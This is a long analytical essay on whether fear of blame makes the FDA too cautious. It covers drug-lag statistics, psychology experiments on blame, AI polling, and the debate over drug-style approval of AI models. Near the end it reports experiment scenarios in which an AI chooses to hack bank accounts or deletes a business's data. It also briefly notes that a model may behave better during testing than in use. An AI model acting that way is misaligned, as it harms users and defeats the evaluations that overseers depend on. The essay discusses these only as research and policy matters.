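It is also unclear when the delay began. A trial of practolol in heart attack patients appeared in 1975. A Norwegian trial of another beta-blocker, timolol, appeared in April 1981 and was much more convincing, with 98 deaths on the drug and 152 on the placebo. The FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors that November. The toll of the delay therefore depends on which trial should have been enough to justify approval.

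| | Delay counted from 1975 | Delay counted from April 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| All suitable patients treated | about 60,000 deaths | about 6,500 deaths |
| 21% of them treated | about 13,000 deaths | about 1,400 deaths |

All four figures rest on Wardell's starting estimate. They are probably all too high, because propranolol was on sale throughout and American doctors could legally prescribe it for unapproved uses. Doctors did have reasons to hesitate, since the company could not give them instructions for such a use and an unapproved prescription would have looked bad in a malpractice suit. Even the lowest figure is a serious number of deaths for one use of one class of drug. But the toll can change more than fortyfold with two reasonable-looking assumptions, so it is weak support for any precise claim about how many people the FDA has killed.

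### Whether fear of blame caused the delay

Officials could have been slow for reasons other than blame. The law required more evidence, and the agency had too few people to read it. Wardell considered the requirement reasonable but objected to how reviewers interpreted it under "constant pressure" to be too strict. He did not try to separate the effect of that pressure from the other causes.

Surveys by Wardell and Lasagna support one premise of the critics' argument, that people harmed by delay don't know it. They asked doctors at an American medical center about twelve drugs available in Britain, and the average doctor had heard of 1.6 of them. Only six of 45 relevant specialists knew of salbutamol, which was already British experts' first choice for asthma. Patients were unlikely to protest about the absence of a drug that their own specialists didn't know existed.

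If officials respond to pressure, reviews should be faster when more people notice the wait. Carpenter tested this in a 2002 article, *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, using the review times of about 450 drugs from 1977 to 2000. The FDA approved drugs faster when the disease they treated got more news coverage and when the richest patient organization for that disease had more money. Approval times also varied with the number of patient organizations, but the relationship was not linear.

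Deadlier diseases get more coverage and also deserve faster review, so Carpenter controlled for how lethal each disease was and how often it put people in the hospital. Publicity was still associated with faster review. This is probably the best statistical evidence that the FDA responds to public attention. But it covers only half of the theory, that visible patients speed the agency up, and doesn't measure how much the fear of a scandal slows it down.

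In a 2003 article in *Health Affairs*, Carpenter and colleagues found that review times fell as the FDA hired more reviewers, and that it made little difference whether taxpayers or drug companies paid for them. Some of the delay that critics attribute to regulators' fear of blame was apparently due to understaffing.

The AIDS protest of October 1988 is the clearest single case. More than a thousand people surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and the police arrested over 170 of them. Some lay on the ground with cardboard tombstones on which they blamed the agency for their deaths. They were drawing attention to the people who die waiting for drugs to be approved, whom Tabarrok much later called the "invisible graveyard". Within two weeks the FDA published rules that let it approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after mid-stage trials, without waiting for the usual large final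 ones.

The protest had less effect than its timing suggests, because a White House task force under Vice President George Bush, which wanted less regulation in general, had already asked for such rules in August. Still, activists had been pressing the FDA for more than a year by then, and it is hard to believe that the agency would have moved as far for a disease whose patients had not campaigned.

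Some of the activists later stopped wanting every new drug approved as soon as possible. In 1991 the FDA approved the AIDS drug ddI largely because it raised counts of certain immune cells, before anyone knew whether it kept patients alive. By 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former leaders of the protests, was urging the FDA to demand a larger trial of a new AIDS drug before approving it. Its members had found that quick approvals left them with several drugs and little idea of how to use them.

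### Deadlines and their side effects

In 1992 the Prescription Drug User Fee Act gave the FDA an incentive to review all drugs faster. The agency agreed to meet deadlines in return for fees from drug companies. By 1997 it had to decide on 90% of ordinary applications within 12 months and 90% of urgent ones within six. The law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, so if the agency missed its targets, it would risk losing the fees and the staff they pay for.

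The General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the law took effect to 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, an economist at the University of Chicago, and three colleagues tried to weigh the gains from faster access to drugs against the harm. They estimated that faster access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies together, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that, even on extreme assumptions, patients lost no more than 56,000 years of life to drugs that companies had submitted under the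 new law and later withdrawn.

Philipson's team calculated those years of life, rather than observing them, by estimating an economic gain and dividing it by $100,000 per year of life. Between a third and a half of the gain was company profit. Counting only the patients' share gives 70,000 to 200,000 years, which still exceeds the upper bound on the harm, though by a smaller margin than the headline figures suggest.

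In the same year, Carpenter and two medical researchers, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that approvals clustered in the last two months before a deadline. Compared with similar drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in those months had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious kind of warning. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates were very uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals.

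FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal and said they could not reproduce the result. Carpenter's team corrected its data and stood by the finding. In 2012, he and other colleagues reported the same pattern from a richer data set. The drugs decided at the last minute may have been the hardest cases, which would have caused more problems whenever the FDA approved them.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Philipson's team added up the effects of the whole law, whereas Carpenter's compared one group of drugs with another. Faster review could have helped patients on balance even if rushed decisions at the deadline let through some drugs that a few more weeks of work would have stopped. This would also fit Carpenter and Ting's finding that shorter reviews in general were not associated with more bad approvals.

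The deadlines matter to the argument about blame because they show that the FDA's caution could change. The agency sped up when Congress attached a penalty to delay, and if Carpenter's result is right, it sometimes sped up too much.

### The right error rate for each disease

None of this shows whether the FDA's standard of evidence is too strict, because that depends on what the right standard would be. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated one for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

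In a typical trial, half the patients get the new drug and half get a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug passes if its patients do better by more than a set amount. By convention, statisticians choose that amount so that a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing. They recruit enough patients to give a drug that works about an 80% chance of passing. The same numbers apply whether the disease is mild or fatal. Montazerhodjat and Lo say trial designers borrowed them from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

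They propose instead choosing the critical amount and the number of patients together to minimize the total expected harm to health. This includes the side effects patients suffer if a useless drug is approved and the harm from their disease if a good drug is rejected, which is greater for deadlier diseases. They took the harm of each disease from a national study of death and disability. They also counted the harm to people who get the worse treatment during the trial.

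| Disease | Best chance of passing a drug that does nothing |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |
| Conventional standard for all diseases | 2.5% |

The version published four years later under the same title (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

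A false-positive rate of 27.9% makes sense for a disease that kills nearly everyone who has it in an advanced form. If 100 effective drugs and 100 ineffective ones were tested in trials of the conventional size, about 80 of the effective drugs and two or three of the ineffective ones would pass under the 2.5% standard. At 27.9%, about 99 effective drugs and 28 ineffective ones would pass. Patients would gain 19 effective drugs and 25 ineffective ones, which is worthwhile if missing an effective drug does at least 1.4 times as much harm as approving an ineffective one, as it surely does for pancreatic cancer.

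Tabarrok welcomed the 2015 paper as proof that the FDA is "far too conservative". In his FEE article he argues that the real bias is worse, because the calculation takes the supply of new drugs as given. Large trials are expensive, so a strict standard also discourages companies from developing drugs. Peltzman's figures support this. Tabarrok also argues that approving a bad drug at least encourages research. This argument is less persuasive, because a company that can sell bad drugs has less reason to look for good ones.

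He also says that regulators eventually correct wrongful approvals but almost never correct wrongful refusals. This is too strong, given how many refused drugs the FDA later approves. But the FDA can't undo the harm to patients who needed a drug in the meantime, or the loss of a drug whose maker gave up.

Tabarrok treats the prostate cancer result as a minor exception, and it is small. The conventional standard is too strict for pancreatic cancer by a factor of about eleven, but too lenient for prostate cancer by a factor of only about two. The exception still matters for the theory, because a simple fear of blame would push the standard in the same direction for every disease. The calculation shows a rule that ignores severity, which would be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others even if nobody at the FDA feared blame.

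The FDA's rule is stricter on paper than the 2.5% standard. Wardell explains that the agency read the 1962 law's plural "investigations" as a demand for at least two successful trials. A useless drug has only about one chance in 1,600 of passing two trials at 2.5% each, a standard that would be too strict even for prostate cancer. But the FDA often makes exceptions. It accepted a single trial with only 50 patients for a drug that cut deaths from one kind of brain infection from 70% to under 30%. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2014 that more than a third of the uses for which the FDA approved new drugs between 2005 and 2012 rested on one main trial. Cancer drugs were especially likely to be approved this way. So the agency already adjusts for severity to some extent, though case by case and without publishing error rates.

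It may become more explicit. The FDA recently issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) discusses the guidance. Using these methods to analyze a trial makes it easier to set a different error rate for each disease, though the two are not the same.

### Unfamiliar risks

In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015), the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argue that the FDA is also too cautious about risks whose size is uncertain, as most risks of new drugs are. People generally prefer a known risk to an uncertain one with the same average, and regulators seem to as well. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think the uncertain risk is often the better choice, because regulators can learn more about it.

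Suppose two drugs would each save 15 lives a year for ten years. The first is known to kill ten people a year, so its net gain is 50 lives. The second is equally likely to kill nobody or 20 people a year, which also averages ten. If it is harmless, it saves 150 lives. If it is deadly, the regulator withdraws it after one year, at a net loss of five lives. Its average gain is 72.5 lives, so it is the better choice, though a regulator who feared headlines would probably choose the first.

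The example works only if the regulator notices the deaths within a year and can then stop them. If it took ten years to notice, the two drugs would be equally good on average. If the worst case were far more than 20 deaths, one bad year could outweigh any benefit the drug might have had.

### Comparisons with Europe and the vaccines of 2020

The drug lag lasted through the 1980s. *The drug lag*, an update for 1977 to 1987, found that Britain was still about 1.9 years ahead on average, although its lead in drugs available in only one of the two countries had narrowed to 70 against 54. The lag later reversed. In a 2012 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Downing and colleagues compared the FDA with its European and Canadian counterparts. For new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, the FDA's median first review took 303 days, compared with 366 in Europe and 352 in Canada. Of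 the 190 drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 64% reached Americans first. The FDA's lead over the European agency was even larger for 2011 to 2015.

The gap with Britain is therefore decades out of date as evidence of the FDA's caution. But a regulator can be faster than its peers and still be too slow, especially if people blame all of them in the same way. Review is also only the last part of the wait. In 1976, by Wardell's figures, a successful drug spent about six years in human trials and two and a half years under review. The user fees shortened review but did little to shorten the trials, where the demand for evidence has most of its effect.

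Casey Mulligan, a Chicago economist who was chief economist of the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 2018 and 2019, returned to the question with newer cases in *Peltzman Revisited* (2022). He looked first at generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. After the government made it easier to bring generics to market in 2017, more companies entered and prices fell. Cheaper copies reduce the reward for inventing new drugs, but he estimated that the savings to patients outweighed this loss. This is evidence that barriers to entry are costly, but it is of little help in judging the risk of harmful drugs, since doctors already know what the original medicine does.

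His second case is the quick approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, whose net benefits he calls unprecedented. He also includes a harm that earlier studies had left out. People who can't get an approved product turn to substitutes outside the FDA's control, which may be neither safe nor effective. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) raises the possibility that nobody is testing those substitutes. An untested vaccine should then be compared with the risks of the substitutes rather than with no risk at all.

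The Covid-19 vaccines also show how the FDA behaves when nobody can overlook the harm of delay. It authorized the first one on December 11, 2020, three weeks after the application, when an ordinary review takes most of a year. But it could have moved faster. In October it had told companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose, although the White House objected, and Britain authorized the same vaccine nine days before the United States did. With thousands of Americans dying of Covid-19 every day that December, a delay of even a week or two could have led to many deaths. But FDA officials worried that people would refuse a vaccine that looked rushed, and many Americans later refused it anyway. The officials therefore had reason to care about appearances in order to save lives, as well as to avoid blame.

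## Experiments and surveys on who gets blamed

Drug approval statistics show how the FDA behaves, but not whether people blame an official more for allowing a harmful product than for holding back a useful one. Psychologists have studied closely related questions since the 1980s, usually by giving people a short story and asking what they would do or who was at fault.

### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

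Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm that someone causes by acting as worse than equal harm that someone allows by doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 20 people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 small children, and a vaccine that prevents the flu completely but sometimes kills. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own one-year-old. Anyone concerned only with the child's survival should have accepted up to 9 in 10,000, but the average answer was about 5.5. The average was almost the same when the question was whether to support a law requiring the vaccine for all children.

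People's answers depended on the details of the story. When the vaccine killed nobody but sometimes failed to stop the flu, they accepted about 7 deaths in 10,000. When it killed only children with a high level of a natural chemical for which no test was available, they accepted about 3, even though the overall risk was the same as in the basic story. A drug reviewer who suspects that some unknown group of patients will react badly is in a similar position.

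Subjects differed in ways the averages don't show. Ritov and Baron wrote in 1990 that most of their subjects showed no bias, but that a substantial minority could still influence policy. But *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that in one of the vaccination experiments most subjects answered well below 9, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all. The two accounts are hard to reconcile.

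Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, tested moral judgment more directly. In one of their stories, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper and wants him to be ill for their match. In one ending, the player recommends a salad dressing that contains cayenne. In the other, the opponent chooses the dressing himself and the player keeps quiet. Ten of 33 people thought recommending the dressing was worse than keeping quiet, and none thought the reverse. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020), replicated one of the 1991 experiments with 313 people.

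*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.77. With an effect that size, if one random person judged a harmful act and another judged an equally harmful omission, the first would be harsher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The effect was stronger for blame than for decisions, which favors the FDA's critics. But there were some signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, and an early poster of the same analysis put the average at 0.80 from the same number of samples, so the figure seems to depend a good deal on the method.

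Some researchers found no omission bias. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003), objected that the vaccination question requires people to trade off probabilities, which is hard, so they asked people to rate how serious some symptoms were instead. Sixty percent rated the symptoms as equally serious whether the disease or the vaccine caused them, and only 8% rated them as worse when the vaccine did. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani, in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* (2020), had 202 women imagine a sick one-year-old and found no difference in how severe the symptoms seemed or how well the women remembered them.

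These are good reasons to doubt that side effects seem worse in themselves. They are weaker evidence about blame, because a parent could find a seizure equally terrible in both cases and still be angrier with the doctor who gave the shot. Answers to the original kind of question are also somewhat related to real behavior. *Nudging Immunity*, an article in favor of vaccinating children at school by default, describes a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which adults who showed omission bias in response to a story were less likely to take a free flu vaccine.

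### People whose job is to act

The evidence on people with official duties, such as regulators, is mixed. Spranca and colleagues described a disease that kills 20% of patients and a treatment that cures it but kills 15%. In 13% of cases, people refused the treatment and said they did not want to be responsible for deaths. It made no difference whether they were deciding as a patient, a doctor or a public-health official. But Ritov and Baron cite their own 1989 experiment, in which people in positions of responsibility showed the opposite bias.

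Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, varied the relationship between the person who did harm and the victim, for example by making them friends or strangers. People's judgments of acts and omissions differed more when the role carried little responsibility. When it carried more, they seemed to care about what happened rather than whether someone had broken a rule. A drug reviewer's role is not much like any of these, but it presumably carries a great deal of responsibility, so "I only failed to approve it" may be a weaker excuse than the critics suppose.

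Recent events also affect whether people blame action or inaction. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) told Dutch students about two soccer coaches who both lost a match, one after bringing in three new players and the other after changing nothing. With no information about earlier matches, 78% of the students thought the coach who had made changes would feel more regret. When both teams had also lost their previous match, 69% chose the coach who had changed nothing, and students also rated him as more responsible for the defeat. The reversal disappeared when the earlier loss was to a much stronger professional team, because that loss was no reason to change anything.

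By analogy, an official who holds back a treatment might get more blame during an epidemic than in an ordinary year, since people are already dying and the public expects someone to act. An official who changes nothing after a drug disaster might also get more blame, which would push officials toward caution.

The legal default also affects which decision counts as doing nothing. Refusing a drug looks like an omission under today's law, but it was an act before 1962, when approval was the default. If omission bias were the whole explanation, officials would be slow both to approve new products and to recall old ones, since a recall is an act that takes a product away from people who already use it. The critics' theory predicts caution in both cases, meaning slow approvals and quick recalls.

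### Judging decisions by their results

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with 20 students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of their experiments online with 692 people. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all rated the decision to operate.

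In the 2023 study, participants who read about a failure rated the same decision about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations lower than those who read about a success. Even participants who said outcomes should not count rated it 0.64 lower. The effects in the 1988 study were only 0.2 to 0.5, probably because each student saw both endings and could try to be consistent. The public is more like the 2023 participants, since it sees only one ending.

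People can rarely use hindsight in this way to condemn a wrongful refusal of an operation or a drug. If the man's doctor had decided against surgery and the man had died at 65, nobody could have known whether surgery would have kept him alive to 70.

Still, outcome bias would not make officials too cautious by itself, because it also flatters decisions that turn out well. Suppose an official approves 100 drugs, of which 92 do well and eight cause scandals. If each success earns her one point of credit and each scandal costs her five, she ends up 52 points ahead, while refusing all the drugs would have earned her nothing. If successes earn her no credit, she ends up 40 points behind and would have done better to refuse. The critics therefore need a further premise, that regulators get little credit for good approvals. This is plausible, because patients who recover are more likely to thank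 their doctor or the company. (An official who prevents a disaster may get little credit either, since voters tend not to reward disasters that never happened.)

### Named victims and statistics

The story of Tommy from Saginaw depends on another tendency, the identifiable-victim effect, in which people care more about a particular person than about a statistic. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to save a named little girl who needs an operation but hardly react to news that a hospital's decline will cause slightly more deaths.

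In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 and then let them donate some of it. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Later studies found little or no effect. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated one of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

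The sizes of the three effects are easier to compare when each is expressed as the chance that a random person from the condition expected to produce the stronger reaction reacts more strongly than a random person from the other condition.

| Tendency | Chance of the expected difference |
|---|---|
| No effect | 50% |
| Identifiable-victim effect | about 53% |
| Omission bias | about 62% |
| Outcome bias | about 71–78% |

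The comparison is rough, because the studies of named victims mostly measured generosity, while the others measured judgments and decisions. But the critics rely heavily on the effect with the weakest evidence.

They could answer that their argument does not depend on ordinary people caring much more about Tommy than about a statistic. A television reporter needs somebody to film, a lawyer needs a client and a congressional committee needs a witness. People who die waiting for a drug cannot easily fill these roles unless they know what they are waiting for, as AIDS patients did. This claim is about how institutions work, so experiments on donations can neither support nor refute it.

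### Blame for harm done with AI

Experiments on AI have mostly measured how people divide blame among the user, the company and the AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. They varied how much the user had asked for, and about 160 British and American participants rated the blame from 0 to 100.

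| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

A further experiment added the developer to the story. People judged that the developer had done a lot to cause the harm. They saw the user as less of a cause than before, but their view of the AI's role did not shrink in the same way.

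An AI system cannot pay damages, so a court has to divide the fault among people and companies. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI agent that deleted a business's data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

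One participant had originally assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, this person assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, so the company was blamed less than before. This was an extreme case, but in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Much of this came from people increasing everyone's share in proportion. In 27% of judgments, the victim's or the user's share rose by more than a proportional increase.

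Neither experiment let participants blame a government. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) didn't either, since its participants ranked only the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI. The stories all begin with harm that an AI caused or helped to cause, and none describes someone who suffered because a useful model was unavailable. These studies therefore don't test how much people would blame an AI regulator for allowing a harmful model or for restricting a useful one.

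The studies suggest one difference from drugs. A patient who takes an approved pill has usually done nothing wrong, whereas a person who uses a model to rob a bank is an obvious culprit. Officials who allowed the model might then get less blame than officials who approved a poisonous drug. When the AI acts on its own, though, there is no such culprit, and people may look harder for someone who should have stopped it.

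### Polls on speed and safety

Pollsters ask people directly what the government should do about AI, but not whom they blame. In 2025 the polling company Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that means fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall, 2025) reports that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans supported the rules. It also reports that 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests.

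Mentioning competition with China does not seem to reverse voters' preference for AI rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a February survey of 1,741 registered voters. Respondents still preferred rules when the question mentioned the risk of falling behind China.

The alternatives matter more. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, put several forced choices to 1,007 likely voters. The results below come from the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

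| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% |

Answers to the third question alone would suggest that most voters want to stop AI, but two thirds of the same voters rejected a ban when they could choose standards instead. Similarly, the AI Policy Institute found that support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when standards were an option.

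Survey questions that don't mention the downsides of caution also produce lopsided answers. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% that the pace was about right and 2% that it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey (2026) from about the same time, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

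Even Gallup's question, which does mention a downside, mentions only slower development, not that anyone might die because a medical discovery came two years late. It also combines safety with data security, so some respondents may have been choosing privacy. The drug critics would expect support for caution to fall if the question described the people who lose from delay, and a pollster could test this by giving half the sample that version.

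If support stayed high, the critics would have a different problem. Officials who restricted AI would be doing what an informed public wanted, so it would be hard to attribute their caution to fear of blame alone.

### From opinions to careers

Most of the participants in these studies were students or paid volunteers judging strangers in a story. An official's career depends on superiors, members of Congress, journalists and future employers, who may not share the public's biases but may still benefit from acting on them. A senator, for example, can think that an approval was reasonable and still hold a hearing about it. The studies did not follow real officials to see whether those who approved a bad drug fared worse than those who delayed a good one.

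The law on vaccines is closer to a real penalty. Ritov and Baron say the Sabin polio vaccine, which occasionally causes polio, is safer on the whole than the Salk vaccine, which sometimes fails to prevent it. Courts had held the Sabin vaccine's producer liable for the cases it caused, but nobody had sued the Salk vaccine's producer. In 1987 the only American maker of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus set aside 70% of the vaccine's price to cover legal claims, while a company that decided not to make a vaccine owed nothing to the children who caught the disease.

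Although these penalties fell on companies rather than officials, they show that an institution can quite consistently punish harmful acts and ignore harmful omissions, even if many of its members would see no moral difference between the two.

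## How far AI models resemble new drugs

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government was considering whether AI companies should have to prove advanced models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Out of Control's online article *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* is the fullest reply based on the argument about blame. It continues a case Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made against AI licensing in 2023. How persuasive the reply is depends on whether AI models resemble drugs in the ways that made the argument about blame plausible for drugs.

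### The case against an "FDA for AI"

The article starts from the drug critics' premises about blame and the invisible graveyard. Its main example is beta-blockers, although it dates the first one's approval for angina to 1978 instead of 1973. Its example of home genetic tests is a closer precedent for AI. For years, Americans could learn about their ancestry from a saliva sample, but the FDA stopped them from getting health results from the same sample. The tests provided information, as chatbots do, and any harm depended on how people used it.

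The article gives two reasons to expect that delaying an AI model will do more damage than delaying a drug. The first is that a drug treats one condition or a few, whereas a general-purpose model can help discover drugs, detect fraud, find security flaws and translate medical records. A regulator who delays the model delays all of these uses.

But generality also multiplies the possible harm. If a model could do 100 times as much good as a drug and also 100 times as much harm, the highest acceptable chance of harm would be the same for both, and the loss from a mistake in either direction would be 100 times as large with the model. The argument therefore holds only if generality adds more benefit than harm. This is probably true of most models so far, but it is disputed for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

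Some of the benefits would have to wait for a regulator even without restrictions on AI models. The first benefit the article lists is reading medical scans, but in the United States, software that does this for diagnosis generally already needs the FDA's permission.

The second reason is speed. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while AI models "often come and go in just 10-15 months". But the first figure is development time and the second is time on the market. Most of a drug's 10 to 15 years goes to research and trials, and the FDA's review usually takes less than a year. It would be fairer to compare review time with time on the market for both products. A review of about ten months is about 7% of the dozen or so years a drug is sold under patent, but it would be most or all of a model's commercial life.

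Even this exaggerates what the public would lose. If a regulator delayed every model by ten months, each would still have its full time on the market, only later, and people would use the older models in the meantime. Suppose a better model arrives every year and is worth $12 billion a year more to its users than the last one. Delaying each model by three months would then cost users $3 billion a year, and delaying each by a year would cost $12 billion a year. These losses could be large, but they reflect the value of the improvement, not of AI as a whole. A patient whose disease has no other treatment loses proportionally much more from a delay.

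The company's loss is different, because a model that spends ten months under review could be nearly obsolete when it goes on sale if rivals don't have to wait. Large companies can survive this more easily than startups, university laboratories and developers who give their models away, so according to the article, approval rules would protect the biggest companies. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, makes the same objection for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Carpenter's model of the FDA gives this objection some support, because the agency in that model needs less evidence from companies it already knows.

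### The case for testing before release

The best-known advocate of drug-style approval is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible. In a podcast released on October 6, 2026, he pointed out that a company can't sell a new drug until it has convinced the FDA, which takes work costing something like a billion dollars. According to iFeng's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the podcast, he thought AI companies should face at least that kind of requirement.

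Hinton does not want to halt AI. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that he considers the technology too useful and too profitable to stop, and that he compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. His main concern is the burden of proof. Companies now release a model and society finds out what is wrong with it, but he wants the company to show beforehand why it is safe enough.

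He also guessed that the situation could become far worse within one or two years, because people are already using AI to improve AI. That timeline is awkward for his proposal, because the FDA's powers grew over more than half a century, starting with a 1906 law that covered only drugs already on sale. An AI regulator could copy some of what the FDA learned, but it could hardly develop similar powers in two years. A veto on release would also miss part of the danger he describes, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

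Another argument for approval is that it makes companies produce information. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies ran trials because they couldn't sell drugs without them. The results helped doctors, insurers and other researchers, and FDA analysts sometimes reached different conclusions from the companies'.

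A fine is a weaker incentive, because a rich company can treat it as a cost of doing business. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company with many products in development has another reason to behave well, since it will soon need the same officials to approve its next drug. This reason should be even stronger for AI companies if they replace their models every year or so.

The AI Now study takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It finds that the FDA's methods fit particular applications better than the general models underneath them. A tool for screening job applicants can be tested against its purpose, but nobody can list all the possible harms of a general model in advance. For general models, the study suggests that the rules banks face for risks to the whole financial system might be a better guide.

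Some advocates use the costs of excess caution as a reason to regulate early. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* contrasts biology, where regulators set limits as the science advanced, with nuclear technology, which began with weapons and without such limits. Accidents like Chernobyl then led to excessively strict rules for an energy source roughly 600 times less deadly than oil per unit of electricity. By this reasoning, a regulator that prevents the first AI disaster may also prevent years of unjustified restriction afterwards. The idea is reasonable, but the nuclear example supports it poorly. The United States had required licenses for commercial reactors since 1954, long before its own worst accident in 1979, and the public still turned against them.

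### What approval regulation requires

Carpenter has spent much of his career studying the FDA. He and Ezell ask what any system of compulsory testing and a regulator's veto needs in order to work. They neither endorse nor reject an equivalent of the FDA for AI.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A particular molecule | A model that users and other companies can modify |
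| An identifiable company | The company that submits the application | A few well-known developers, but many businesses that adapt their models |
| Measurable risks | Known kinds of injury, counted in large trials | Unfamiliar harms, some of which nobody has imagined |
| Visible testing | Registered trials, which outside doctors help to run | Mostly private tests, with incomplete records |
| Visible development | Hard to sell a new drug in secret | Large training runs need large data centers, but later changes are easy to hide |

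It is hard to identify the product being approved, because a model can change after its review. Someone can train it further or connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and either may give it abilities that the reviewers never tested. Reviewing every change would be an impossible amount of work for the regulator, but if no changes were reviewed, the approval would soon mean little. Changes also make it harder to learn from experience. When thousands of patients take the same molecule, researchers can combine their records, but they may learn nothing about one modified model from an accident with another.

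Carpenter and Ezell think measurement is perhaps the most important obstacle. Toxicologists know, for instance, that drugs often injure the liver, how to detect the injury and what usually follows. AI testers often try to make a model misbehave, but this finds only the kinds of misbehavior they think to look for. Regulators' stress tests of banks had a similar problem before 2008, because they did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than it does in use.

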